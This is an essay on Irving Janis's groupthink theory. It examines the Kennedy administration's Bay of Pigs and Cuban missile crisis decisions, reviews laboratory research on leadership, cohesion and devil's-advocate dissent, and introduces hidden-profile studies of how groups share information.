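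Kennedy wanted Castro gone, but not through an operation that looked American. On 11 March he rejected the Trinidad plan as too open, and four days later the CIA offered a landing in thinly populated swampland about 100 miles to the west. The new site had an airstrip, so the exiles' bombers could seem to come from inside Cuba, which made American involvement easier to deny. The Joint Chiefs called the site feasible but preferred Trinidad. They noted that few Cubans might be able to reach the new site to help, and the move did make the operation less likely to succeed.

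The move also removed the fallback. Kennedy had found the plan more acceptable because a beaten brigade could escape into the mountains near Trinidad and fight on as guerrillas. On 29 March he asked whether this was still possible, and Bissell replied that they would have to withdraw the whole force. Yet the committee Kennedy set up to investigate the failure concluded that he and his senior officials had approved the landing partly because they believed the brigade could fight on as guerrillas. He seems not to have reconsidered his support for the plan after hearing Bissell's answer.

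On 4 April Senator William Fulbright spoke against the landing, but the other advisers at the meeting supported it. Two days later, according to notes in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Rusk said the plan was as good as anyone could devise, which fell short of calling it good. A confident telegram from the brigade's American military adviser then removed most of Kennedy's doubts.

On 15 April the exiles' bombers destroyed only part of Castro's air force. Kennedy called off the next strike on Rusk's advice, and two CIA officials who objected turned down an offer to put their case to him directly. The surviving Cuban planes sank two supply ships on 17 April, and the brigade surrendered on the 19th, out of ammunition. The Cuba Study Group (1961), Kennedy's committee, traced the shortage to the lost ships and to earlier decisions. It also reported that senior officials had directed the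 project through ad hoc meetings, without considering written operational plans or arranging to record their decisions. The group included Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, and Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, so its inquiry was not disinterested. According to the CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961), Rusk told senators on 1 May that there had been no hasty last-minute decisions.

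### Janis's model, step by step

*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the later form of Janis's model, which is a causal chain. Certain prior conditions produce concurrence-seeking, which leads to eight symptoms, then to seven defects in how the group decides, and finally to a low chance of success.

Cohesion is the main antecedent of groupthink, and Janis held that it was necessary but not sufficient. He added structural faults: a group cut off from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favoured answer, no tradition of methodical procedure, and members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. The last antecedents are situational. The group is under stress from an outside threat and has little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, or its confidence is low because of a recent failure or a very difficult or morally awkward task.

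Some of Janis's conditions for groupthink fit 1961 well. Secrecy kept out people who might have objected, and the Study Group described a lack of method. Bissell added time pressure by warning that the CIA could not hold the exile force together beyond early April. But the administration was new and had no recent failure to recover from, and Kennedy did not use his position as chair to push the plan. By Janis's account, he probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let CIA officials answer each doubt at once instead of asking whether others shared it.

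Most of the symptoms can be matched with an event. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, appears in several of these events.

| Symptom | What happened in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Advisers believed they could hide the American role, even after news of the plan began to leak |
| Rationalising away warnings | Janis's examples come from other cases. The nearest match is the guerrilla fallback, which went on reassuring people after Bissell had ruled it out |
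| Belief in the group's own morality | Fulbright stated his misgivings, and Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | Advisers thought Castro's air force and army weak, and Castro unable to put down an uprising |
| Pressure on dissenters | When Kennedy asked members to vote, he did not call on Schlesinger, whose serious misgivings he knew about |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected strongly in a memorandum but in meetings asked only "a few timid questions" |
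| Illusion of unanimity | Everyone assumed a consensus, while Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had different assumptions about the plan |
| Self-appointed "mindguards" | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger not to push his objections. Rusk did not pass on those of three officials outside the group |

One of those three officials, Rusk's deputy Chester Bowles, told Rusk on 31 March that he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing" (*Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, 1961). In February, Schlesinger had written to Kennedy that a "drastic decision" should come only after they had exhausted every alternative (*Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*). These memoranda are better evidence than the memoirs because their writers did not yet know that the landing would fail.

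The defects of groupthink fit the Bay of Pigs decision less neatly. Groups with groupthink consider too few alternatives and objectives, do not re-examine the option they favour or the ones they rejected, seek little information, use it selectively and make no contingency plans. By March the advisers were mostly discussing versions of one landing, and they had no good plan for failure. But Kennedy had repeatedly sent the plan back, and the Joint Chiefs had sent three officers to Guatemala to inspect the brigade. Janis's remark that no adviser questioned the CIA's assumptions is too strong, because the Joint Chiefs wrote in February that success depended on local support, and officials argued that month about whether Cubans would rise up. Since people disagreed early on, the question is why so few still objected in April.

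### The same men in October 1962

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. According to the New York Review of Books, only a handful of people in Washington knew about the sites from the 16th until Kennedy's televised speech on the 22nd. This group became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council.

Janis believed that Kennedy had learned from 1961. During the 1962 missile crisis, Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so that he wouldn't intimidate anyone. His advisers broke into subgroups and came back to argue out their differences. They questioned outside experts, challenged proposals beyond their own departments' responsibilities and reopened decisions. Robert Kennedy recalled in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that one subgroup wrote up the case for a naval blockade and another the case for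 an air strike, and that the two groups then exchanged papers and criticised each other's arguments. The president chose the blockade.

Janis turned these practices into advice. He recommended that leaders begin without stating a preference and that several groups work on the same question under different leaders. Members should consult trusted colleagues outside the group, and after a first agreement the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting for everyone to air remaining doubts. He admitted that these steps might prolong debate in a crisis, hurt feelings and increase the risk of leaks.

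Because nearly the same men advised Kennedy both times, Janis could set aside the idea that they had been stupid in 1961. But more than procedure had changed. In 1961 the advisers were judging another agency's well-advanced project, while in 1962 they had to devise their own response. By then they had also been through a failure, and they faced a possible nuclear war. In *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, a CIA review that also covers Janis's book, Ermarth notes that Janis mentions the nuclear threat almost as an aside. Kennedy's absences also had a second purpose, because he kept some campaign engagements that week so that reporters would not suspect a crisis.

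### What the recordings added

Kennedy secretly taped the meetings. Welch and Blight point out in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other participants did not know, except possibly his brother. Janis did not have these tapes when he wrote. The Kennedy Library began releasing them in 1983, but the historian Sheldon Stern calculates on the History News Network that 77% of the ExComm recordings came out only in 1996 and 1997.

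Stern expected a hardened Cold Warrior and was surprised by Kennedy's caution. His History News Network article *When John Kennedy Stood Alone and Saved Us from Catastrophe* describes Kennedy resisting pressure for military action during the missile crisis. McNamara and Robert Kennedy called for bombing or invasion on the first day. On October 19 the air force chief, Curtis LeMay, compared a blockade with the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. On October 22 Fulbright, who had opposed the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, called for an all-out invasion.

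The hardest test came on 27 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had privately offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, but he now publicly demanded that it also remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought that any reasonable person would see this as "a very fair trade". In History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On*, Stern describes the day's argument. Bundy warned that the trade would damage the alliance with Europe, and McNamara wanted Kennedy to reject it publicly. When Rusk drafted a reply that set Turkey aside, Kennedy asked whether that wasn't a rejection of the trade. He and his advisers did not persuade each other.

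He then sent the reply they wanted, mostly to placate them, and invited eight of them to the Oval Office. There Rusk suggested that Robert Kennedy privately tell the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed once the crisis was over. The group quickly agreed and kept the offer from much of the ExComm. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

The tapes support Janis on one point, since the advisers clearly did not suppress their objections to please Kennedy. But their debate did not produce the settlement. If the ExComm had decided by majority on the 27th, it would have refused the trade. Kennedy listened to the arguments, then used his authority to act on his own view, with a small group helping him work out how. The other advisers shared a view of the alliance, but the recordings don't show whether they reached it independently or reinforced one another.

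The recordings are limited as evidence because Kennedy switched the machine on himself and knew it was running. It covered the rooms he used, so the subgroup meetings at the State Department that Janis admired are mostly missing, and historians depend on notes and memoirs for those. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis in American Memory*, Stern rejects the memoir *Thirteen Days* as an accurate account of the meetings.

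Kennedy hid the trade even from Eisenhower, and those who knew kept silent for more than 25 years, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up*. Janis therefore classed the crisis as a success without knowing how it had ended. He also did not know how Kennedy's circle had treated Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had dissented by favouring a trade of bases. According to Foreign Policy's *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson* (2022), two friends of Kennedy published an article weeks later in which an unnamed official said that Stevenson had "wanted a Munich". By then Kennedy had secretly conceded something close to what Stevenson had proposed.

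Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, interprets this as punishment for breaking with the consensus. She also argues that the ExComm never questioned its premise that the missiles were part of a Soviet plan against West Berlin. Khrushchev, she says, was responding to the missiles in Turkey and to American covert operations against Cuba. If she is right, the advisers' good arguments about how to respond rested on a poorly examined view of why they had to.

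### Scoring the cases

The psychologist Clark McCauley reached a similar view in 1989 from Janis's own case descriptions. He divided the missile crisis into a quick decision that the United States needed a tough military response and a slower one about what form it should take. He thought only the quick decision showed groupthink. The transcript of the first morning partly supports him, since even Kennedy spoke as if the United States would certainly take out the missiles.

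McCauley also checked eight antecedents in each case. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reports the counts.

| Decision | Antecedents present | McCauley's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 3 of 8 | Groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | 4 of 8 | No groupthink |
| Crossing into North Korea, 1950 | 5 of 8 | Groupthink |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 of 8 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis, slower decision | 5 of 8 | No groupthink |
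| Missile crisis, quick decision | 6 of 8 | Groupthink |
| Escalation in Vietnam | 6 of 8 | Groupthink |
| Watergate cover-up | 8 of 8 | Groupthink |

The Bay of Pigs and the careful half of the missile crisis had the same number of groupthink antecedents, so the number doesn't distinguish them. Two antecedents, cohesion and outside threat, were present in all eight cases. For the other six antecedents, Aldag and Fuller calculate that the groupthink cases had 21 of a possible 36 (58%), and the other two cases had 5 of 12 (42%). Without Watergate, the groupthink figure drops to 50%. McCauley concluded that the best predictors were insulation, a leader who promotes an answer, and similarity among members.

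McCauley also asked whether members had really been persuaded. Janis mainly had in mind people who come to believe in the group's plan, but McCauley found compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance, in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions. Schlesinger, for example, knew he was holding back his doubts about the Bay of Pigs. A private vote would have brought out doubts like his.

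In 1992, Philip Tetlock and colleagues tested Janis's classifications of seven cases, along with three others he had suggested as possible examples of groupthink. Coders described each group as a historian had portrayed it, using a Q-sort, a method of ranking a fixed set of statements from least to most characteristic. The researchers then compared these descriptions with ideal patterns of groupthink and vigilant decision-making. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications and his suspicion about Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany. The other two cases, President Ford's rescue of the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran, did not fit groupthink. Carter's mission failed and eight servicemen died, so a careful group can also fail.

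Tetlock and colleagues then estimated how strongly the steps in Janis's model were linked. Faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and the symptoms to defective decisions. Cohesion and a stressful situation had only weak links to concurrence-seeking. Ten cases are few for such an analysis, and the coders scored historians' accounts rather than the meetings themselves. The books they used for the missile crisis were written before most of the tapes came out.

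Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth (1987) tested the last step in Janis's theory, that defective decision-making leads to bad outcomes, on 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. They scored each crisis for the seven defects of decision-making and for its results. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. This supports the claim that the way a decision is made affects its outcome, but not that groupthink caused the defects. A lack of time could also cause both careless work and a bad result.

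### Choosing cases by how they ended

Janis picked failures and looked for what had gone wrong. He compared them with two successes, but he chose those by their outcomes too. If doubters kept quiet in 40 of 50 failed decisions and also in 40 of 50 successful ones, we would have no reason to blame their silence for the failures. Aldag and Fuller argue that a theory built on fiascoes can't even explain fiascoes, because it has too little to compare them with. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that a group had done badly inferred that its members had worked together badly. Historians and memoir writers know how the decisions turned out, so they may make the same inference.

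In 1998 Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that Janis had not had. He concluded that much of this evidence does not support Janis. He argued that Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage to themselves, and that the wish to preserve a close group mattered less than Janis thought. This fits well with the planning record, which shows that Kennedy moved the landing and cancelled an air strike to hide the American role, and that he worried about the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles. Another rival account, in *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998), is that members tried to outdo one another in toughness towards an enemy.

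Kennedy himself seems to have partly blamed the CIA. Documents that the National Security Archive (2026) posted for the 65th anniversary show that he considered reorganising or even dismantling the agency.

### What Janis's defenders reply

According to Ermarth, Janis considered four common excuses for the Bay of Pigs (politics, inexperience, secrecy and advisers' fear for their reputations) and found them all insufficient. A defender of Janis could add that a political motive explains why Kennedy wanted a quiet landing, but not why his advisers accepted the loss of the guerrilla fallback. Kramer's account and Janis's may each explain part of the decision.

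The weak results for cohesion also do less damage to Janis's theory than they seem to, because he called cohesion necessary but not sufficient. If nearly every group in a sample is close-knit, cohesion can't distinguish the good decisions from the bad ones, just as oxygen can't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't. To refute him, critics need to find groupthink in a group that was not cohesive. Bertram Raven offered an example in 1974, arguing that Nixon's men in Watergate were tied to Nixon but not to one another. Janis answered that the five who made the main decisions were close at the time.

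Esser thinks that research has not validated groupthink theory, but that the theory has produced many testable ideas and it is too early to discard it. He and a colleague had earlier proposed treating groupthink as a syndrome that observers recognise by its overall pattern, even if some symptoms are missing. That definition would fit the 1961 evidence, but it would also make it easier to find groupthink in any failure. Janis himself wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms had to be present, along with the antecedents and the defects.

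Some later work supports Janis. In *Decision-Making during Crisis*, Beckner compared Kennedy's handling of the Bay of Pigs, the missile crisis and Vietnam, and found that the cases with more groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo argues that readers have missed Janis's point that leaders can steer a group simply by letting their view be known. Kennedy mostly asked questions in the 1961 meetings, but Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind.

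## Laboratory tests of leaders, cohesion and appointed dissenters

Historians can show that Kennedy's advisers were a close group and that some of them kept their doubts to themselves, but not that closeness caused the silence, because nobody can rerun the meetings with advisers who were less close. In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign some groups a domineering leader or a reason to fear failure, so a consistent difference between the groups has to come from what the researchers changed. But the groups are usually made up of students who discuss an invented problem for half an hour and have little to lose.

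### Leaders who push their own solution

Esser reviewed 11 of these laboratory studies in 1998. In the earliest, Matie Flowers (1977) had 40 groups of four play the administrators of a school that was short of money, faced a possible strike and had an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some groups were made up of friends and others of strangers. Flowers trained the leaders to be either directive or open to everyone's ideas. She also gave each member some facts that the others lacked, which let her count how many facts came out in discussion.

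Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and shared fewer facts, but groups of friends did not differ from groups of strangers. The second result did not fit Janis's model, which put cohesion at its centre, so Flowers suggested revising the theory to drop cohesion as a critical variable.

Carrie Leana (1985) used a similar design with 52 groups, which had 20 minutes to decide which employees a company in crisis should lay off. Her cohesive groups were made up of students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Groups with directive leaders again proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to accept the solution the leader had announced early on. Cohesion made a difference this time, but the effect was the opposite of what Janis predicted, because the groups of strangers held back more information than the groups of classmates did.

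Leana also asked members what they privately thought of their group's decision. Members with directive leaders agreed with it less. They were complying, as Clark McCauley thought some of Kennedy's advisers had done in 1961.

In Ahlfinger and Esser's *Testing the groupthink model* (2001), groups whose leader promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided sooner than groups whose leader did not. Groups assembled from people inclined to conform were no more prone to groupthink than the rest. Esser's 1998 review lists a study by Richardson (1994) with the same design and nearly the same results. It is probably an earlier report of the same experiment, so the two should count as one.

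Esser counted five laboratory studies of leadership, four of which supported Janis. The fifth had mixed results, since its promotional leaders discouraged dissent but their groups considered more alternatives. The leadership studies used different tasks and ways of choosing leaders, which makes their agreement more convincing. Of the seven studies that varied or measured cohesion, four found weak or mixed support for Janis, two found no effect, and Leana's found the opposite of what he predicted.

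Part of the leader effect is nearly built into the experiments, however, because groups whose leaders are told to restrict discussion should be expected to discuss less. The early experiments provide little evidence on whether the decisions were also worse. Flowers did not score the quality of her groups' solutions, and Leana's task had no expert ranking to compare the answers with. In a 1978 experiment by John Courtright, cohesive groups instructed to cooperate and examine few ideas disagreed least, but their solutions were as good as those of the other groups.

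### Cohesion under threat

The advisers Janis studied were close and under pressure, but most of the early experiments made students friendly without putting them under threat. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues varied both cohesion and threat in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). They also thought that earlier researchers had created the wrong kind of cohesion, because friends don't necessarily think of themselves as a group.

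The researchers divided 180 students into groups of three. To create cohesion, they gave some groups a name, such as "Rattler", to wear on tags and had the members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups got no name and listed their differences. To create a threat, the researchers set up a video camera and told the students that tapes of badly functioning groups would be used to train other students and company staff.

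Each group then advised a factory where work piled up at the station of an ageing employee called Joe. Coders scored the advice from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers scored 1, because the case ruled it out. Removing Joe, the solution most groups tend towards, scored 3, and rotating the workers every hour scored 7.

| Average quality of the solution | No threat | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Not cohesive | 2.32 | 3.87 |
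| Cohesive | 3.40 | 2.39 |

Cohesive groups did badly under threat, as Janis would expect. But averaged across the threat conditions, cohesive groups scored 2.9 and the others 3.1, almost no difference. An experiment that varied only cohesion could therefore easily have found no effect, as Flowers did. This supports Janis's view that cohesion is necessary but not sufficient for groupthink.

But the groups with neither cohesion nor threat did just as badly, which groupthink can't explain. Janis had suggested separately that members of such groups might bargain to win instead of looking for a good answer, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

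The intermediate steps in Janis's theory were also missing. He predicted that threatened cohesive groups would censor themselves, put pressure on dissenters and consider few alternatives. But members of cohesive groups reported feeling more comfortable raising objections than members of other groups did, and they listed no fewer alternatives. Turner and colleagues reply that people may not notice that they are suppressing doubts, and that a group can feel tolerant because it allows objections that don't matter. That is plausible, but it means that questionnaires can't provide strong evidence for or against the theory.

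In a later experiment with 41 cohesive groups, Turner and colleagues gave some threatened groups an excuse by playing background music and saying it would probably distract them and harm their performance. In an earlier check, the music had not affected how well groups did on the task.

| Cohesive groups | Average quality | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 3.66 | 20 |
| Threat | 2.17 | 26 |
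| Threat, with music to blame | 3.68 | 29 |

Threatened groups that could blame music for a poor performance did as well as the unthreatened groups. Turner and colleagues conclude that groupthink is an effort to protect the group's good image. People who fear looking incompetent sometimes perform worse in ways that give them an excuse, which the music already provided. The threatened groups without music also took longer than the unthreatened groups, which doesn't fit the usual picture of a group rushing to agree.

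These are the clearest laboratory results in favour of something like groupthink, but they come from one research team, one task and groups that had existed for only a few minutes. A meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues (1994) of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did find signs that cohesion harms decisions in larger groups when it is based on members liking one another rather than on commitment to the task.

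Outside pressure can also make groups more careful. Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld (1991) had students play prison administrators after a riot and told some that they would be accountable for their decisions. The accountable groups found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects among men but not among women. Accountability is a kind of threat, so researchers would need to vary it alongside other threats in one experiment to see why it helps groups and they harm them.

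### Two predictions out of 23

Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, tried to test Janis's whole model at once by measuring all 24 of its variables. Sixty-four groups of four, all formed for the study, discussed a role-play problem on video. Of 23 predicted links between individual variables, two were statistically significant in the predicted direction, seven were significant in the opposite direction, and 14 were not significant.

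If none of the links existed and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect about one significant result among 23. Park found nine, most of which contradicted Janis. Chance is a poor explanation for that many, even though tests on the same 64 groups aren't independent. The other 14 results are less informative, because a study with 64 groups would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about a third of the time.

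The groups in this study had no history together, and Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, notes that their decisions had no real consequences. Janis wrote about tense decisions in close groups, so a defender of his theory can argue that Park tested the model where it doesn't apply. But that argument would also discount nearly every other experiment on the theory, including the ones that support it.

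Ramon Aldag, the management scholar who criticised the theory with Sally Fuller in the 1990s, is less patient with it. In *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* (2022) he asks why the idea persists, and answers first that "it's a really good story." The examples are vivid and easy to follow, and people can fit the concept to almost any failure. Dominic Cummings, formerly the British prime minister's chief adviser, used the word 15 times when he gave evidence to Parliament about the handling of Covid-19. Aldag thinks the theory's fame also discourages research, because readers find results that support it unsurprising and dismiss results that contradict it. He doesn't mind if people use "groupthink" to mean too much concurrence-seeking, as long as they realise that psychologists knew about that danger long before Janis and that evidence for it does not support the rest of Janis's model.

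Esser values the theory mainly for the research it has prompted. He argues that it is too early to demand a laboratory demonstration of the whole model, because researchers don't agree on how to create cohesion or measure the symptoms. His point about measurement is reasonable. One commercial questionnaire asks five questions about each of the eight symptoms. Using answers from 284 people, Richardson reported that the reliability of the eight scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.7. At 0.02, the five answers about a symptom are almost unrelated. Esser reanalysed Richardson's data and found three underlying factors instead of eight. The questionnaire may be flawed, or the symptoms may not be distinct.

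Esser and Aldag draw on much the same studies, and their practical conclusions differ less than their tone. In *Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) introduced a collection of papers that covered the full range of opinion and noted that all of them relied on the same evidence. If the leadership results are right, a chair who wants to hear objections should keep quiet about her own preference at first, as Janis recommended. This advice doesn't depend on the rest of his model.

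### Deciding together or through a leader

A leader can hold back her opinion and still have the last word. Curşeu, Jansen and Chappin (2013), in *Decision Rules and Group Rationality*, compared this arrangement with a joint decision. They gave 617 Dutch students ten problems that often mislead people, first alone and then in 176 groups of three or four. One problem asked which lottery ticket was more likely to win, the one with the numbers 1 to 6 or one with 7, 12, 18, 24, 33 and 45. (They are equally likely.)

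In 91 groups, the members talked until they all agreed on an answer. In the other 85, a leader whom the teacher had picked at random decided after getting each member's input. On average, students solved 4.4 problems alone and groups solved 5.1. Relative to their members' solo scores, consensus groups did about 0.7 of a problem better than leader groups, which works out to a gain over the average member of roughly 1.1 problems for consensus groups and 0.4 for leader groups.

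Neither arrangement matched the best member on average, although the consensus groups came closer. *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together* adds that reaching consensus takes time and effort. The benefit of consensus also depends on what it is compared with. In a study that Esser cites, Kameda and Sugimori (1993) found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough.

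In the Dutch study, members of the leader groups, unlike those in the other groups, weren't allowed to discuss the problems with one another, so nobody could point out a mistake in a colleague's answer. The result may therefore show the value of discussion more than the harm of having a leader. Adding a third set of groups, which discussed the problems freely before a leader decided, would help distinguish the two effects. That arrangement is also closer to Kennedy's in October 1962, when he heard his advisers argue and then overruled most of them.

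### The devil's advocate

A leader can't make the others disagree just by keeping quiet, so one of Janis's nine recommendations was to assign at least one member at every meeting to play devil's advocate and argue against the plan. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which from 1587 appointed someone to argue against each candidate for sainthood. The Church abolished the traditional role in 1983, but it invited one of Mother Teresa's real critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her when it was considering her case.

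Management researchers took up the devil's advocate method, along with a variant called dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival plan. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, describe both as promising ways to make people think in more complex terms. They had 25 groups use one of the two methods on a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer. Every group had organised dissent, so the comparison doesn't show whether either method beats an ordinary discussion.

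Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed dissenter could bring the benefits of a real one. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, people sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. Each participant favoured a low sum. The researchers had written all the messages from the other members in advance, and two of those members agreed with the participant. In some groups the remaining member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the member's own opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

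Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. A devil's advocate is meant to make people question their position, but the participants who had faced one thought of more reasons for the low sum they already favoured.

One possible reason is that an appointed critic's objection carries less information. Suppose 30% of a committee's plans are bad, and a sincere colleague objects to 70% of the bad plans and 20% of the good ones. When she objects, the chance that the plan is bad rises from 30% to 60%, even before anyone has heard her reasons. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so his objection alone leaves the chance at 30%, and only the content of his argument can change it.

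Nemeth's other experiment shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and a confederate typed the same scripted objections in every condition with a dissenter. Participants thought she was either giving her own view or playing devil's advocate. When she played devil's advocate, the others did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed with what she was arguing, or knew that she believed it, depending on the version. Afterwards, each participant suggested as many solutions as possible.

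Only the unappointed dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. None of the three devil's advocates did, not even the one everyone knew was sincere. Her belief and arguments were as informative as the unappointed dissenter's.

Nemeth's explanation is that people respond differently to someone playing a role, whatever that person believes. Someone assigned to dissent shows no courage by speaking up, and others have no reason to try to change the mind of a person who has to keep arguing. A genuine dissenter who persists makes people consider that they may be wrong.

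This seems to conflict with the finding that printed arguments about Linda persuaded many readers without a speaker, but the tasks differ. Anyone can check whether Linda must be married or unmarried, but no one can prove what an injury is worth, so people have more reason to care who is objecting and why. Researchers could test this explanation by having a devil's advocate argue for the right answer to the Linda problem. If it is correct, the role should matter much less there.

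Nemeth's results have other limits. The "authentic" dissenter was also reading from a script, so the effect depended on the others thinking her sincere. The experiments measured thoughts and ideas, which may or may not lead to better decisions. Because the words never varied, the experiments also did not test the practical case for a devil's advocate, who may look for a problem that nobody would otherwise have noticed. A committee of five who all like the cheaper boiler could still gain from asking one member to find out what the bid leaves out.

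German researchers reached a similar but less one-sided view by forming groups whose members really disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that differing opinions did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. Confidence seemed to explain part of the effect. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues later studied real disagreement in committees whose members held different facts.

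Real disagreement and an appointed devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), groups of three made a series of decisions about dividing money between two options. Groups often keep putting money into a failing choice, but this tendency was weaker in groups with both kinds of dissent. The role may make members who already disagree feel freer to say so, although the experiment doesn't test that directly.

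Turner and colleagues warn that if groupthink is a defence of the group's image, as their theory holds, an appointed critic may feel like another attack and make the group more defensive. The same could happen with outside experts or the "second-chance" meeting that Janis recommended. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a more demanding exercise, in which someone spends several days writing out why a decision is wrong and then has to defend that case under questioning. She considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a real dissenter, because the writer has to take seriously the possibility of being wrong.

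## Hiring committees whose members hold different facts

Unlike the Kennedy advisers who kept quiet about their doubts in 1961, the members of a hiring committee can say exactly what they think, reason well, and still choose the wrong person, because each has seen only part of the evidence. One has called a referee, another has read the application closely, and a third once worked with the candidate. They need to share these facts before they argue about what the facts support.

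Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, decisions in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine facts they hold separately. Suppose Irene, Jack and Karen have to choose a school librarian. Seven facts favour Price, four favour Quinn, and all eleven matter equally. All three members know the four facts that favour Quinn, but each knows only three of the seven that favour Price.

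| Member | Facts in favour of Price | Facts in favour of Quinn | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene | Has run a library, speaks Polish, has excellent references | Has a degree in the subject, interviewed well, lives nearby, can start at once | Quinn, 4 to 3 |
| Jack | Has run a library, raised money for books, can repair the computers | The same four | Quinn, 4 to 3 |
| Karen | Has run a library, started a reading club, trained volunteers | The same four | Quinn, 4 to 3 |
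| All three together | Seven facts | Four facts | Price, 7 to 4 |

All three prefer Quinn, and given what each of them knows, they are right to. A secret ballot would not help, and a chair who asked for objections would hear none. No member knows enough at the start to prove that Price is better, whereas in the four-card problem every student could see all the cards and one student could solve it for the rest.

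### Choosing a student president

The American psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the pattern of seven facts against four in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985) and ran the first experiment on it. Students read about three invented candidates for student body president, then met in groups of four to choose one. There were 16 facts about each candidate, which other students had rated beforehand. By their ratings, Candidate A had eight good facts, four bad and four neutral, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral.

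In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, although the members had all eight between them. Stasser and Titus warned everyone that their descriptions might be incomplete and that other members might know different things.

| Facts | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A | Members who preferred A afterwards |
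|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all of them | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Split, so that most members would favour B | 25% | 24% | 20% |
| Split, so that members would divide between B and C | 21% | 12% | 17% |

Of the groups with all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with split facts. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions. In the groups whose facts favoured B, his support rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. Members also recalled more of the winner's good points after discussion, most of which they had all known already. They recalled no more of his bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

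Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as any other. Seven groups whose members held different facts chose A, and each included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

The "best" candidate was not necessarily the best choice for every student. Even with all the facts, a third of the students working alone preferred B or C, and a student who cared mostly about dormitory rules might have had good reason to. But these differences in preference don't explain the gap between 83% and 18%, because the students who got all the facts were chosen at random.

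### Why common facts come up more often

Stasser and Titus later proposed a simple explanation, described in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality* (Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, 2005). A fact stays out of a discussion only if everybody who knows it fails to mention it. If each member mentions each fact they know with probability p, independently of the others, a fact that n members know comes up with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

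| Members who know the fact | Chance that it comes up if p = 0.3 | Chance that it comes up if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 66% | 94% |
| 4 | 76% | 97% |

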